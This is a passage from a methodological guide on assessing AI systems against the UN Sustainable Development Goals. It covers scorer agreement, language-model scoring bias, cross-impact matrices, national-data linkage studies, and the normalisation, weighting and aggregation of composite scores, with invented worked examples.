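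Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If the assessors had agreed on 21 harms and 21 non-harms and disagreed on the other eight effects, four in each direction, their percent agreement would again be 84, but kappa would be 0.68. An assessor should therefore publish the whole table, because different patterns of answers can produce the same figure.

For an ordered scale such as the Danish one, ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between + and ++ as seriously as one between +++ and −−−. Weighted kappa treats smaller disagreements as less serious, but someone has to choose the weights, which means assigning distances to a scale that only has an order.

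High agreement does not mean the scores are right. Two assessors who both rely on the utility's own figures can agree perfectly and miss the same harm.

### Recording disagreement

Assessors should score alone before they talk, and keep those first scores. In a discussion, a junior member may give way to a senior one, or people may agree because they are tired. If the group records only its final score, readers can't tell whether the members really agreed. The group can still settle on a joint score afterwards, as long as it records the individual scores too.

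The reason for a disagreement matters more than its size. Suppose one assessor scores the water restrictions − and another scores them −−−. If they disagree about how many hours the taps are dry, meter readings can settle it. If one counted only registered customers and the other included tenants, they need to revisit the boundary they set. If they agree on the facts but one thinks three dry hours a day is much more serious, more data won't help. The assessment should then report both scores with the reasons, because an average would hide the dispute.

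An explicit category for doubtful cases also helps, because readers can then see how much a result depends on a lenient reading. Armitage and colleagues labelled some publications "borderline relevant". For Goal 2, on hunger, 80 per cent of their sample was relevant without the borderline cases and 90 per cent with them.

### Language models as scorers

A language model can read thousands of project descriptions in the time a panel needs for one. Most published tests, however, measure how well models identify the goal a text is about, not how well they score effects. *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025) found that small models with well-designed prompts could match larger ones, such as OpenAI's GPT, at this task. The models had to choose a single goal for each text, which suits cataloguing better than impact assessment because one AI system usually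 affects several goals.

A text can also be about a goal because it describes a harm. A report on a data centre's emissions concerns Goal 13, but a tool that only matched topics might count it as evidence of progress. *Polarity Detection of Sustainable Development Goals in News Text* (2025) tests whether models can tell a positive effect on a goal from a negative one. Its test texts come from a collection of more than 40,000 excerpts, averaging about 90 words each, that over a thousand volunteers had sorted by goal. Even a correct classification would reflect only what the text claimed, and a project's own description may exaggerate.

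Models also seem to score leniently. *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026) gave 500 robotics papers to four models from different developers, with identical prompts. All four classed almost every paper as aligned with at least one goal, most often Goal 9, on industry and innovation. Their broad agreement is better evidence of a shared bias, or of a question so loose that almost any engineering paper passes, than of accurate scoring.

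*SDGBiasBench* (2026) found a related problem in models that interpret images as well as text. It tested them with multiple-choice questions about the goals' indicators and with tasks that required numerical estimates. The models' answers tended to be biased in a direction that varied by area of sustainability, and the models relied too much on prior assumptions instead of using all the material they were given. The researchers reduced the bias by comparing a model's outputs for different versions of the input and reweighting them. This correction requires the model's internal score for each possible answer, which developers of closed models usually do not provide.

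Some of these tests used models that are now old, and newer ones may do better. An assessor can check any model by changing the facts and seeing whether the score changes. For instance, the assessor could give it two descriptions of the water utility that differ only in whether the restrictions fall on poor households or golf courses. If the score for Goal 10 stays the same, the model is probably responding to the general subject and not to who goes without water. The assessor could also include a few projects with no plausible link to a goal, to see whether the model can answer "none".

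Until a model passes such tests on cases people have already scored, it is safer to use it to find possible effects and sources than to give scores, because an assessor can reject a false suggestion in a few minutes. The assessor should also avoid counting several models as several independent opinions.

### Checking forecasts against outcomes

An assessment made before a system goes live is a forecast, and someone should later check whether it was right, which is possible only if the forecast was specific. "Less water lost" is too vague. A checkable forecast would be that, by the end of the second year, the utility's meters will show losses 100 million litres a year lower than they would have been without the project. If the true saving is 80 million litres a year, the forecast was 25 per cent too high.

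The baseline needs reviewing at that point, because nobody could have predicted a drought or a burst main. One good approach is to introduce the system in only some districts at first. If losses fall by 12 per cent in those districts and by 7 per cent in similar districts without it, the system probably accounts for about 5 percentage points of the fall.

Forecasts of likelihood need a different check, since a single event cannot show whether "20 per cent likely" was right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Suppose an assessor gave three effects probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and all three occurred. The score is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.64) ÷ 3, or about 0.25. A perfect score is 0, and an assessor who answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25. Three forecasts are far too few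 to judge an assessor, but an organisation that keeps its forecasts from many projects could learn whether its assessors are too optimistic, and whether they are more so about benefits than about harms.

Züger told Döbereiner that rebound effects, in which extra use cancels out a saving, can be determined only in retrospect. The utility should therefore track the total water it takes from the river as well as the litres the system saves, because the river is no better off if the utility uses the savings to supply a new golf resort.

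Harms to people need their own follow-up, because a utility's meters don't record who fell ill. Complaint counts are a poor substitute, since a low count may mean that few people have problems or that few know where to complain. Someone outside the project team should revisit the households from the first assessment, including those that have moved away, because the restrictions may be why they left.

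## Tracing effects from one goal to another

A household that moves away because its taps run dry may have to change schools or give up a job nearby. The harm starts under Goal 6 (water) and reaches Goals 4 (education) and 8 (work). An assessor who scored each goal on its own could miss the later harms, or fail to notice that all three harms have the same cause.

An effect can also turn from good to bad as it passes from one goal to another, as when AI raises economic growth but the gains go mainly to the rich. An assessor who looks only at Goal 8 (economic growth) will record a benefit, and one who looks only at Goal 10 (inequality) may miss the harm because the system does not itself set wages or taxes. Goals also conflict outside AI. Sætra cites research which found that climate change threatens 16 of the goals and that action against it could undermine 12.

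Researchers look for links between goals mainly by asking experts how progress on one affects another, or by searching national statistics for goals whose indicators rise and fall together.

### The seven-point scale

Experts usually score links on a scale that Måns Nilsson, Dave Griggs and Martin Visbeck proposed in *Nature* in 2016:

| Score | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | Indivisible | Ending discrimination against women is inseparable from giving them an equal chance to lead |
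| +2 | Reinforcing | Access to electricity powers pumps that irrigate fields |
| +1 | Enabling | Electric light at home lets children do homework at night |
| 0 | Consistent | Education for all has no significant effect on ocean conservation |
| −1 | Constraining | Limiting climate change can narrow the options for supplying energy |
| −2 | Counteracting | Higher consumption, meant to boost growth, works against cutting waste |
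| −3 | Cancelling | Full protection of a nature reserve rules out public recreation there |

Each pair of goals needs two scores, because a link may run in only one direction. Electricity at home helps children learn, but better schools do not directly supply electricity. Scores also depend on location. Crops grown for fuel often compete with food crops for land, yet in the Nordic countries the market for bioenergy has supported farmers and forest owners.

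The numbers represent the kind of link between goals, not its strength, so electric light that helped a million children would score +1, lower than the +2 for a dozen irrigation pumps.

### The cross-impact matrix

A cross-impact matrix is a table of these scores, with the same goals or targets down the side and across the top. *Towards systemic and contextual priority setting for implementing the 2030 Agenda* (Weitz, Carlsen and colleagues, 2017) presents one for Sweden. It uses two targets from each goal, which gives 34 targets and 34 × 33 = 1,122 links. (All 169 targets would give 28,392.) Each score describes how progress on the row's target would influence progress on the column's. The four researchers, one of whom was Nilsson, divided the links among themselves and then checked all the scores together.

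Here is a much smaller matrix, with invented scores. Progress on Goal 9 (innovation) reinforces Goal 8 (growth), and growth constrains Goal 10 (inequality):

| Progress on | Effect on Goal 9 | Effect on Goal 8 | Effect on Goal 10 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 9 | – | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Goal 8 | 0 | – | −1 | −1 |
| Goal 10 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Column sum | 0 | +2 | −1 | |

A row sum gives a goal's net influence on the others, and a column sum gives their net influence on it. In the Swedish matrix, effective institutions (target 16.6) had the highest row sum, at 51, and exports from developing countries (17.11) had the lowest, at −9. Weitz and colleagues attribute the low score partly to the fact that the goals cover little of what Swedes gain from trade, such as lower prices. A matrix can therefore make something look harmful because the list of goals leaves out its benefits.

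A row sum counts only the direct effects of a goal or target, not the further effects that follow from them. In the small matrix, Goal 9 scores +2 and appears unrelated to inequality. In the Swedish matrix, four of the five targets with the most positive influence support climate policy (13.2), but climate policy makes six other targets harder to reach, including affordable housing.

### Second-order influence

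To include the next link in each chain, Weitz and colleagues use this formula:

Total influence of *i* = Dᵢ + ½ × Σ (Iᵢⱼ × Dⱼ)

Dᵢ is the row sum of target *i*, Iᵢⱼ is the score of the link from *i* to *j*, and Dⱼ is the row sum of *j*. Σ means adding up the products for every other target *j*. The factor of one half reflects an assumption that influence weakens with distance.

In the small matrix, Goal 9 links only to Goal 8, with a score of +2, so its row sum is +2. Goal 8 has a row sum of −1. The total for Goal 9 is 2 + ½ × (2 × −1) = +1, so including the harm to equality halves Goal 9's influence.

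The result depends heavily on the weight. *Linkages between the Sustainable Development Goals and health in Somalia* (Adem, Nor and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula without the half, which would reduce Goal 9's influence to 2 + (2 × −1) = 0. The result depends as much on the labels. If the scorers had called the link from growth to inequality "counteracting" (−2) instead of "constraining" (−1), the total would be 0 even with the half, and "cancelling" (−3) would make it −1. Weitz and colleagues themselves warn that the scale does not measure strength, yet the formula multiplies its numbers as if it did.

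Multiplying also turns two negative scores into a positive one. Suppose a policy constrains growth (−1), and growth counteracts waste reduction (−2). The formula gives the policy ½ × (−1 × −2) = +1 for its indirect effect on waste reduction, which offsets the −1 for growth. This is right only if slower growth reduces waste as much as faster growth increases it. Weitz and colleagues accept that a lack of progress may not have the exact opposite effect of progress.

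In a large matrix, indirect effects far outweigh direct ones. In the Swedish study, the total for effective institutions rises from 51 to 567 when second-order links count at half weight, so about 91 per cent of it is indirect. The average row sum is about 20, and multiplying 51 by half of that gives 510, which is nearly all of the indirect part. In Somalia, the figure for Goal 16 (peace and institutions) rises from 35 to 963.

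Counting second-order links changes the order of the targets less than it changes their totals. In Sweden, the top three and bottom three targets stayed the same, while social protection fell from 12th to 17th and energy efficiency rose from 17th to 10th. (Weitz and colleagues describe these moves as 9th to 17th and 14th to 7th, but tied targets share a place in their first ranking, and their table lists energy efficiency 10th in the second.) Weitz and colleagues acknowledge that the case for using second-order links to set priorities is so far only mathematical, because nobody can judge a priority until a government has acted on it.

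Tracing effects in this way depends on the first scores. In Somalia, 35 experts from government, business, universities and civil society worked in five groups for two days to score links between 16 goals. Each group reviewed another's scores, and all the experts discussed disagreements and voted on those they could not resolve. They were a broader group than four researchers in one institute. But *A stakeholder group assessment of interactions*, which reports a similar exercise in Cambodia, warns that different experts might have judged the links differently, and that scores of this kind cannot establish the direction of cause and effect.

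### Correlations in national data

Using national statistics avoids the need to choose experts. *A Systematic Study of Sustainable Development Goal (SDG) Interactions* (2017), by Pradhan, Costa and colleagues, compared 122 official indicators for 227 countries, using data from 1983 to 2016. They first reversed the sign of indicators that should fall, such as maternal deaths, so that a rise always meant progress. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation for each pair of indicators in each country, which runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two series put the years in the same order. They called a statistically significant correlation above 0.6 a synergy and one below −0.6 a trade-off.

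Synergies outnumbered trade-offs in most countries. Goal 1 (poverty) had synergies with most other goals. Goals 8 (work and economic growth), 9 (industry and innovation), 12 (consumption and production) and 15 (life on land) had many trade-offs. One of the clearest was within Goal 8, where, in 77 per cent of countries, growth in income per person conflicted with using fewer materials. These trade-offs matter for AI because its benefits so often appear under Goals 8 and 9.

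Some of the synergies arise because the UN lists the same indicator under more than one goal. The number of people affected by disasters, for example, counts under Goals 1, 11 and 13, so it correlates with itself when those goals are compared. Pradhan and colleagues kept these repeats to follow the official list, and they acknowledge that this raises the number of synergies.

They also acknowledge that some third process could drive both indicators in a pair, but argue that a pattern found in many countries is unlikely to be due to chance. This argument is stronger against chance than against a third process, because two series that both rise steadily for 20 years will correlate almost perfectly in every country, even if neither affects the other. *A generic network theoretic based model to classify SDG indicators* (2025) reports many correlations below −0.9 in Indian data, which opposite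 long-run trends could easily produce.

Fahim, Imran and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this problem in *Beyond Sustainable Development Goal (SDG) Accelerators*. They took yearly scores on all 17 goals for 114 countries from 2000 to 2024, and used year-to-year changes instead of levels. For each of the 272 possible links, they ran a Granger test, which checks whether recent changes in one goal help to predict the next change in another, beyond what the second goal's own past predicts. About 14 links would pass at the usual threshold by luck alone, so they applied a stricter one. Eighty-four links passed, 40 of them synergies and 44 trade-offs.

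Unlike a correlation, the test can separate the two directions of a link. Progress on poverty tended to be followed by progress on inequality, but progress on inequality tended to be followed by slower progress on poverty.

The 84 links are not very stable. When Fahim and colleagues used one year of past changes instead of two, only about half of the links remained, and the new ranking of the most influential goals had almost no relation to the old one (a correlation of 0.03). The links also varied between countries, and for the typical link, only 54 per cent of countries showed the sign that the study reports. *Inequality traps detected in sustainable development goals data* (2025) cites earlier work in which low-income countries had synergies across all the goals, while trade-offs began to appear at higher incomes.

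Experts and data give quite different pictures of how often goals conflict:

| Study | Source of the links | Links that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Weitz and colleagues | Four researchers, Sweden | 4% of 1,122 |
| Adem and colleagues | 35 experts, Somalia | 3% of 240 |
| Pradhan and colleagues | Correlations, up to 227 countries | Under 40% of indicator pairs in about 140 countries |
| Fahim and colleagues | Changes over time, 114 countries | 16% of 272, or 52% of the 84 that passed |

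The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the studies define a link differently, but the experts found strikingly few conflicts. One plausible reason is that people asked about "progress" imagine it done well. Pradhan and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for an expert study of Goal 7 (energy), which found mostly synergies where their own data showed a mix of synergies and conflicts. They argue that the experts described benefits that were possible in theory but that countries had not fully achieved. An assessor who relies on an expert matrix should therefore also look for harms it may have missed.

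### Why national links do not predict one system's effects

Fahim and colleagues distinguish four levels of evidence for a link, from weakest to strongest. At the first level, two outcomes move together. At the second, a change in one helps to predict a later change in the other. At the third, the pattern also appears in independent data. At the fourth, someone acts on the first outcome and shows that the second changes as a result. Expert scores and Pradhan and colleagues' correlations are at the first level, and Fahim and colleagues place their own work no higher than the third. *Synergies, Trade-offs, and Structural Pathways* (2026), a study of a single country, also states that it does not establish the effects of interventions. Chaniotakis and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on links between the goals and found that most methods capture associations instead of causes, and that researchers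 have rarely replicated the results.

The two links in the small matrix show how little an assessor can take from existing research. Fahim and colleagues found that progress on Goal 9 tended to come before progress on Goal 8, but only in 55 per cent of countries. They also tried to estimate how economic growth affects income inequality, but could not get a usable result from the data.

Even a well-established national link between two goals could mislead, because it averages over all the ways in which countries have made progress. A government that builds rural roads and a firm that automates its warehouses may both raise growth, but the money reaches different people. If most past growth came from projects like the roads, the national figures would be a poor guide to the effects of automating warehouses. SINTEF's focus groups are more useful to an assessor because they discuss the links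 for one technology instead of a whole country. But they produce opinions, which somebody still has to check where the system is in use.

Matrices and national data are most useful for suggesting which chains to investigate. For the water utility, a link between Goals 6 and 3 (health) is a reason to ask whether the restrictions make people ill. The assessor can write out the steps: the taps run dry, households store water in open buckets, the water becomes contaminated, and someone falls ill. An interviewer can count the buckets, and a laboratory can test the water. Each step should have its own evidence, because a chain is less certain than any of its parts. If each of three steps has a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all three is about 34 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

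Some effects also take years to pass from one goal to another. In the national data, child mortality fell gradually over the four to five years after sanitation improved. An assessor who checked only at the end of the first year might wrongly conclude that better sanitation had no effect.

### Counting each effect once

Tracing chains makes it easier to count a benefit twice, at its source and again at every goal it reaches. Suppose the water saved cuts the utility's costs by $100,000 a year, and the utility passes $60,000 of that on to poor households through lower bills:

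| Effect | Goal | Reached through | Size of the effect | Amount to add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower costs for the utility | 9 | – | $100,000 | $40,000, the part it keeps |
| Lower bills for poor households | 1 | Goal 9 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Smaller gap between rich and poor | 10 | Goal 1 | $60,000 | Nothing |
| Total | | | $220,000 | $100,000 |

All three effects are real and belong in the record, but the project created only $100,000. The "reached through" column shows which entries describe the same money. The Goal 10 entry records who received the benefit and does not add to the total.

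Assessors can count an effect at its source, as Sætra does when crediting AI's benefits to innovation, or at the end of the chain of consequences. Life cycle assessment, a method for adding up a product's environmental effects, can measure effects at the end of the chain. *Linking the UN SDGs to Life Cycle Impact Pathway Frameworks*, by 2.-0 LCA consultants, describes a project for the UN's environment agency that applied the method's "impact pathways" to the goals. One of the options was an end-point measure, which records the final effect on people or nature, for example as years of healthy life. End-points are closer to what people care about, since a new invention matters mainly for what people do with it, but the evidence is usually stronger at the source because an end-point requires evidence for every step in between.

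When one cause has several separate effects, an assessor can count each of them. For example, a village well saves people hours of walking and also prevents infections. But the assessor should not add "access to clean water" as a third benefit of the same kind, because the saved hours and prevented infections are much of what makes that access valuable.

Households harmed in more than one way should also be counted only once. The utility's restrictions affect 100 households and count against both Goal 6 and Goal 10, but the number of households harmed is 100, not 200. If people in 15 of those households also fall ill, the illness is a further harm, but the total is still 100.

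A cross-impact matrix can hide double counting in its scores. In the small matrix, a scorer might give the direct link from Goal 9 to Goal 10 a −1, reasoning that innovation leads to growth and growth widens inequality. Goal 9's row sum would fall to +1, and the formula would then subtract another 1 for the same harm through Goal 8, for a total of 0. To prevent this, whoever runs the exercise should tell scorers to leave out any effect that passes through another goal in the matrix. A reviewer can then check whether they did by reading the written reason for each score.

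## Combining the scores

An assessor who has counted each effect once still has figures in different units, such as litres, tonnes and households. Someone choosing between two systems may want a single number for each. Producing that number takes three steps: converting the figures to a common scale (normalisation), deciding how much each criterion counts (weighting) and combining the results (aggregation). A different choice at any step can change which system ranks first.

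The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It deals with indices that rank countries, but the arithmetic is the same for AI systems.

Take an invented example. A health service wants to diagnose more patients early. Option A is a large AI model that runs in the cloud, B is a small model that runs on devices in each clinic, and C is more staff and no AI. The assessor has scored them from 0 (worst) to 100 (best) on four criteria:

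| Option | Health (Goal 3) | Equality (Goal 10) | Work (Goal 8) | Climate (Goal 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: large cloud model | 90 | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| B: small model on clinic devices | 60 | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| C: more staff, no AI | 40 | 60 | 65 | 40 |

A finds the most cases, but clinics with poor internet connections cannot use it. B misses more cases but works everywhere. C creates jobs and reaches neglected patients, but the staff drive long distances.

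### Putting figures on one scale

Min-max scaling converts a figure *x* to a score by measuring how far it lies between the worst and best values on the scale:

Score = 100 × (*x* − worst) ÷ (best − worst)

Suppose the health scale runs from 0 to 1,000 patients diagnosed early each year. A, with 900, scores 90. The climate scale runs from 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year (worst) to 0 (best). C emits 60 tonnes, so it scores 100 × (60 − 100) ÷ (0 − 100) = 40. The formula assumes that equal steps in *x* matter equally, so it cannot turn ordinal scores, such as the Danish pluses and minuses, into quantities.

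The assessor has to choose the two ends of each scale. Using the best and worst of the options themselves avoids having to decide what a good result would be, but adding another option can then reverse the order of the others.

Rescaled in this way, A averages 66.7, B 56.9 and C 50. Now a contractor offers option D, a chatbot that would replace most of the clinics' reception staff. On the original scales it scores 50 for health, 30 for equality, 5 for work and 45 for climate. B beats it on every criterion, so nobody should choose it. But D's very low score for work stretches that scale, which shrinks A's lead over B on work from 66.7 points to 16.7:

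| Option | Average without D | Average with D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 66.7 | 72.9 |
| B | 56.9 | 75.6 |
| C | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| D | – | 23.8 |

B now ranks first, although neither A nor B has changed. A supplier selling B could get this result by persuading the service to consider D.

Adding up ranks has the same weakness. In one of the handbook's examples, four countries get points for their rank on each of seven indicators, and the totals put them in the order a, b, c, d. Removing d, which came last, reverses the order of the other three. TOPSIS, a popular method that scores options by their distance from an ideal one, can also reverse rankings. *TOPSIS-RAD* (2026) cites several papers on the problem.

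Fixing the ends of the scale prevents this. If the assessor sets the work scale before seeing the options, D gets a poor score and the other scores stay the same. The ends can come from a target or a legal limit. The assessor can instead divide each figure by its baseline, as *Biomass-to-Methanol, Waste-to-Methanol, or PtX* does when it compares new ways of making methanol with production from fossil resources. That would suit many AI assessments, since they need a baseline anyway, but it fails if the baseline is zero.

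### A weight is an exchange rate

The most common way to combine scores is the weighted arithmetic mean:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a score, each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. With a weight of 0.25 on each criterion, A gets 55, B 53.75 and C 51.25.

As the OECD handbook stresses, a weight in a sum is a rate of exchange between criteria, though people often take it to mean how important a criterion is. Equal weights make one point of health worth one point of climate. On the scales above, that makes 10 early diagnoses worth 1 tonne of carbon dioxide, a rate few people would accept if asked directly.

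The rate also depends on the ends of the scales, because the value of one unit is the weight divided by the length of the scale. If the climate scale ran from 1,000 tonnes to 0, the same weight of 0.25 would make a tonne worth one diagnosis instead of ten. "Climate counts for a quarter" therefore has no definite meaning until the assessor publishes the scales. For the water utility, a weighted sum would likewise set how many litres make up for restricting one household's supply, even if nobody had discussed it.

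Adding the scores also assumes that effects on different criteria do not make each other worse. The handbook gives a counterexample from ecology, in which several acidifying pollutants together harm plants much more than their separate effects would suggest.

### The SDG Index

The best-known combined score for the goals is the SDG Index, which rates countries from 0 to 100. The latest edition uses 101 indicators for all countries, according to the Sustainable Development Report's *Methodology* (2026).

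Where possible, the top of each scale comes from the goals themselves, such as zero poverty or universal access to water. For some indicators it comes from a scientific target, such as zero greenhouse gas emissions. For the rest, it is the average of the five best countries. The bottom is the 2.5th percentile, which only the worst few countries fall below. Countries worse than the bottom score 0, and countries better than the top score 100.

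The compilers average a country's indicators within each goal, then average the 17 goal scores, so each goal has a weight of 1/17. They chose equal weights because the experts they consulted could not agree on any others and because governments had committed to treating the goals equally. Equal weights prevent a goal from counting more because it has more targets. But an indicator still counts for less if its goal has many indicators.

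Equal weights let a country offset a poor result on one goal with a good result on any other. *The Unsustainable Development Index*, a critique of the SDG Index, compares Spain and Peru in 2025. Peru was 22.7 points ahead on Goal 12 (consumption and production) and 10.7 ahead on Goal 13 (climate). Spain's 38.9-point lead on Goal 9 (industry and innovation) outweighed both, and Spain scored 81 overall to Peru's 73.

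The critique also shows that giving the goals equal weights does not give them equal influence on the ranking. Health, education, industry and cities can each explain more than 80 per cent of the variation in countries' overall scores, because countries that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Oceans and life on land each explain less than 10 per cent. Countries with good scores on Goals 12 and 13 tend to rank lower, and the critique concludes that the index punishes environmental performance. That conclusion goes too far, because a country that gains a point on Goal 13 and loses nothing elsewhere always gains overall.

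In their separate dashboards, the compilers try to limit how far good scores can offset bad ones by colouring each goal according to the country's two worst indicators. They also warn against treating a difference of two or three places in the ranking as meaningful.

The index is too coarse to score a single deployment, but its method of setting the top of each scale is worth copying. It uses aims such as universal access, which are useful because they stay the same whichever options are being compared.

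### Choosing the weights

Even with equal weights, the result depends on how the assessor divides up the criteria. Suppose the health service replaces equality with two criteria, access for poor patients and access for rural patients, and each option scores the same on both as it did on equality. Each of the five criteria now has a weight of 0.2, so equality counts for 0.4 in total, although nobody meant to change its weight. The sums become 48 for A, 54 for B and 53 for C, which moves A from first to last.

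The service could instead use a budget allocation, in which each member of a panel divides 100 points among the criteria and the assessor averages the results. The handbook recommends this for at most 10 to 12 criteria, fewer than the 17 goals. It also suggests that ordinary voters are the proper experts when the choice is between things as broad as the economy, society and the environment.

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), developed by Thomas Saaty, people compare criteria two at a time. The method is very common in this field. *Setting a shared development agenda*, a study of priorities in the Dominican Republic, cites a review of 143 papers that applied multi-criteria methods to the 2030 Agenda. Of those 143 papers, 73 used AHP and apparently only five covered all the goals.

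For each pair, the panel says which criterion is more important and by how much, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (nine times as important). Four criteria need 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6 comparisons, and 17 goals need 136. The assessor puts the answers in a matrix and calculates the weights from its main eigenvector, which most statistical software can do. If the panel considers equality twice as important as each of the other three criteria, and those three equally important, equality gets a weight of 0.4 and the others get 0.2 each.

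AHP also tests whether the answers are consistent. If health is twice as important as work, and work is twice as important as climate, then health should be four times as important as climate. A panel that calls health and climate equally important has contradicted itself. The inconsistency ratio is 0 for perfectly consistent answers and averages about 1 for random ones. For these three answers it is about 0.19, which is above the usual limit of 0.1 but within the 0.2 that some researchers accept.

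Consistent answers can still produce misleading weights, because AHP treats judgements of importance as exchange rates. A panel member who says that health is twice as important as climate has probably not thought about how many patients are worth a tonne of carbon dioxide.

Swing weighting avoids this by putting the ends of the scales into the question. The panel imagines an option that scores 0 on everything, with no early diagnoses, 100 tonnes of emissions and so on. It chooses the criterion it would most like to move from worst to best and gives that change 100 points, then rates the other changes against it. Suppose these are its answers:

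| Change from worst to best | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Health: from 0 to 1,000 early diagnoses | 100 | 0.40 |
| Equality: from score 0 to 100 | 80 | 0.32 |
| Work: from score 0 to 100 | 60 | 0.24 |
| Climate: from 100 tonnes to 0 | 10 | 0.04 |

Each weight is the number of points divided by the total of 250. Climate gets only 4 per cent because 100 tonnes is a small amount, even if everyone on the panel considers climate change a grave problem. One tonne is now worth one early diagnosis (0.04 ÷ 100 = 0.40 ÷ 1,000), and the panel can revise its answers if that seems wrong. With these weights, A scores 58.8, B 55.6 and C 52.4.

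The results of all these methods depend on who answers. *Integrating generative AI and machine learning classifiers for solving heterogenous MCGDM*, a study of why employees leave, used language models as seven "virtual experts" to make the AHP comparisons. This is quick, but the health service's weights determine what some patients give up for others, so the people who set them should be answerable to those patients.

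### The geometric mean

The weighted geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

G = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ

With four equal weights, the geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the scores. A gets the fourth root of 90 × 20 × 60 × 50, which is 48.2, while B gets 53.6 and C gets 50.0. A falls from first to last because of its poor score on equality.

The handbook illustrates the difference with two countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other scoring 6 on everything. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first country's geometric mean is only 2.14. Raising a 1 to 2 would increase the first country's geometric mean by 19 per cent, while raising a 6 to 7 would increase the second country's by only 4 per cent. A geometric mean therefore gives countries a stronger incentive to improve their worst results. The Human Development Index, a UN measure based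 on health, schooling and income, has used a geometric mean since 2010.

The exchange rate in a geometric mean changes with the scores. With equal weights, one extra point of equality is worth about 90 ÷ 20 = 4.5 points of health for A, but only 60 ÷ 55 = 1.1 points for B. This seems reasonable if the health service thinks very unequal access is especially bad.

It still allows compensation. A would overtake B if its work score rose from 60 to 92, even if its equality score stayed at 20. Only a floor or a strict form of outranking can rule that out. *Tracking the SDGs in an 'integrated' manner* (Biggeri, Clark and colleagues, 2019) proposes a different index for countries, meant to overcome the problems of both means.

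Zeros are another problem, because a single 0 makes the whole product 0. If the assessor set the ends of each scale at the worst and best options, A would score 0 for equality, B for work and C for health, so all three would have a geometric mean of 0.

### Testing how firm the result is

Sensitivity analysis means changing the assumptions to see whether the result changes. The handbook recommends varying the choice of criteria, the normalisation, the weights and the aggregation. As an example, it compares five ways of weighting the Technology Achievement Index for 23 countries. Finland came first every time, but switching from equal weights to AHP moved South Korea from fifth to second and the Netherlands from sixth to eleventh.

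The health service could begin with a table like this:

| Method | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 55.0 | 53.8 | 51.3 | A |
| Arithmetic mean, equality 0.4 and the others 0.2 | 48.0 | 54.0 | 53.0 | B |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 48.2 | 53.6 | 50.0 | B |
| Geometric mean, equality 0.4 and the others 0.2 | 40.4 | 53.9 | 51.8 | B |

B comes first in three of the four rows, but that does not count in B's favour, because the assessor chose which rows to include. A would come first again in a row that used the swing weights and an arithmetic mean.

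It is more informative to find the weight at which the winner changes. The next table varies one weight at a time and divides the rest equally among the other three criteria, using the arithmetic mean:

| Criterion | A comes first if its weight is | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Above 21.7% | B comes first, or C below 14.3% |
| Equality | Below 27.6% | B comes first, or C above 50% |
| Work | Between 14.3% and 57.1% | B comes first below this range, C above it |
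| Climate | Anything below 100% | A and B tie |

All the weights start at 25 per cent, so raising the weight on equality by less than three percentage points is enough to make A lose its lead. No panel can set weights that precisely. The panel does not need to argue about the weight on climate, however, because no value would put another option ahead of A.

An assessor can also change all the weights at once by having a computer try thousands of random sets, as the compilers of the SDG Index do. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, the arithmetic means give these results:

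| Option | Comes first | Comes last |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 34% |
| B | 22% | 15% |
| C | 26% | 51% |

A comes first most often but also comes last in a third of cases, while B rarely comes last. The 52 per cent is not the probability that A is the best choice, because the random sets of weights include many that nobody would defend, such as those that put 90 per cent of the weight on climate.

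The scores are also uncertain. A's lead disappears if its health score is 85 instead of 90. If nobody knew B's effect on work, B's equally weighted average could be anywhere from 41.25 to 66.25. Reporting that range is better than entering 0 for the missing score, because 0 means the worst possible result on this scale.

The assessor could summarise this for the health service: "A leads B by 1.25 points out of 100 if all four criteria count equally. B leads if equality counts for more than about 28 per cent, if health counts for less than about 22 per cent, or if we use a geometric mean." The managers would know that their decision depends mainly on how much unequal access they will accept in return for more diagnoses.

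Small teams can do at least part of this. *Sustainability diet index*, a study that ranks dishes, compares results from equal weights with results from weights chosen by nutrition experts. The Joint Research Centre's *COIN Tool* implements many of the handbook's recommendations.

### Published rankings of AI

No published ranking of AI applications seems to use the goals as weighted criteria. The closest is probably *Ordering Artificial Intelligence Based Recommendations to Tackle the SDGs* (Alonso, Montes and colleagues, 2021), which ranks proposals for using AI and related technologies. It used 17 online surveys, one for each goal, in which people chose between two proposals at a time. A proposal's score against another was its share of the votes. Anyone who liked or disliked both equally gave each half a vote.

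The surveys did not set any weights between goals. They show which proposals people preferred but do not measure what the proposals would do. The respondents were anonymous, and the invitations went largely to academics and engineers, so the people the technologies would affect may have had little say.

Other rankings use different criteria. In *Evaluating AI-Driven Mental Health Solutions* (2025), the same tool stayed first when the researchers combined two ranking methods. Its high scores for user satisfaction and clinical outcomes kept it there, but such agreement does not show that the scores are right.

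Adding up points across goals could also encourage exaggeration, because a project would gain points for every goal it claimed to address. IRCAI (2022), an international research centre on AI that compiles a list of 100 AI projects for the goals, reported that about a third of entries claimed to address more than four goals. It suspected that some applicants had overstated their projects' relevance to the goals.

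### The Digital and Green Index

Thelisson and colleagues do propose explicit weights in their ESG Digital and Green Index, where "ESG" stands for environmental, social and governance. The index rates a company, not a deployment, from its answers to a survey. It combines the results with a weighted arithmetic mean:

| Part of the index | Weight | Share of the total for each category |
|---|---|---|
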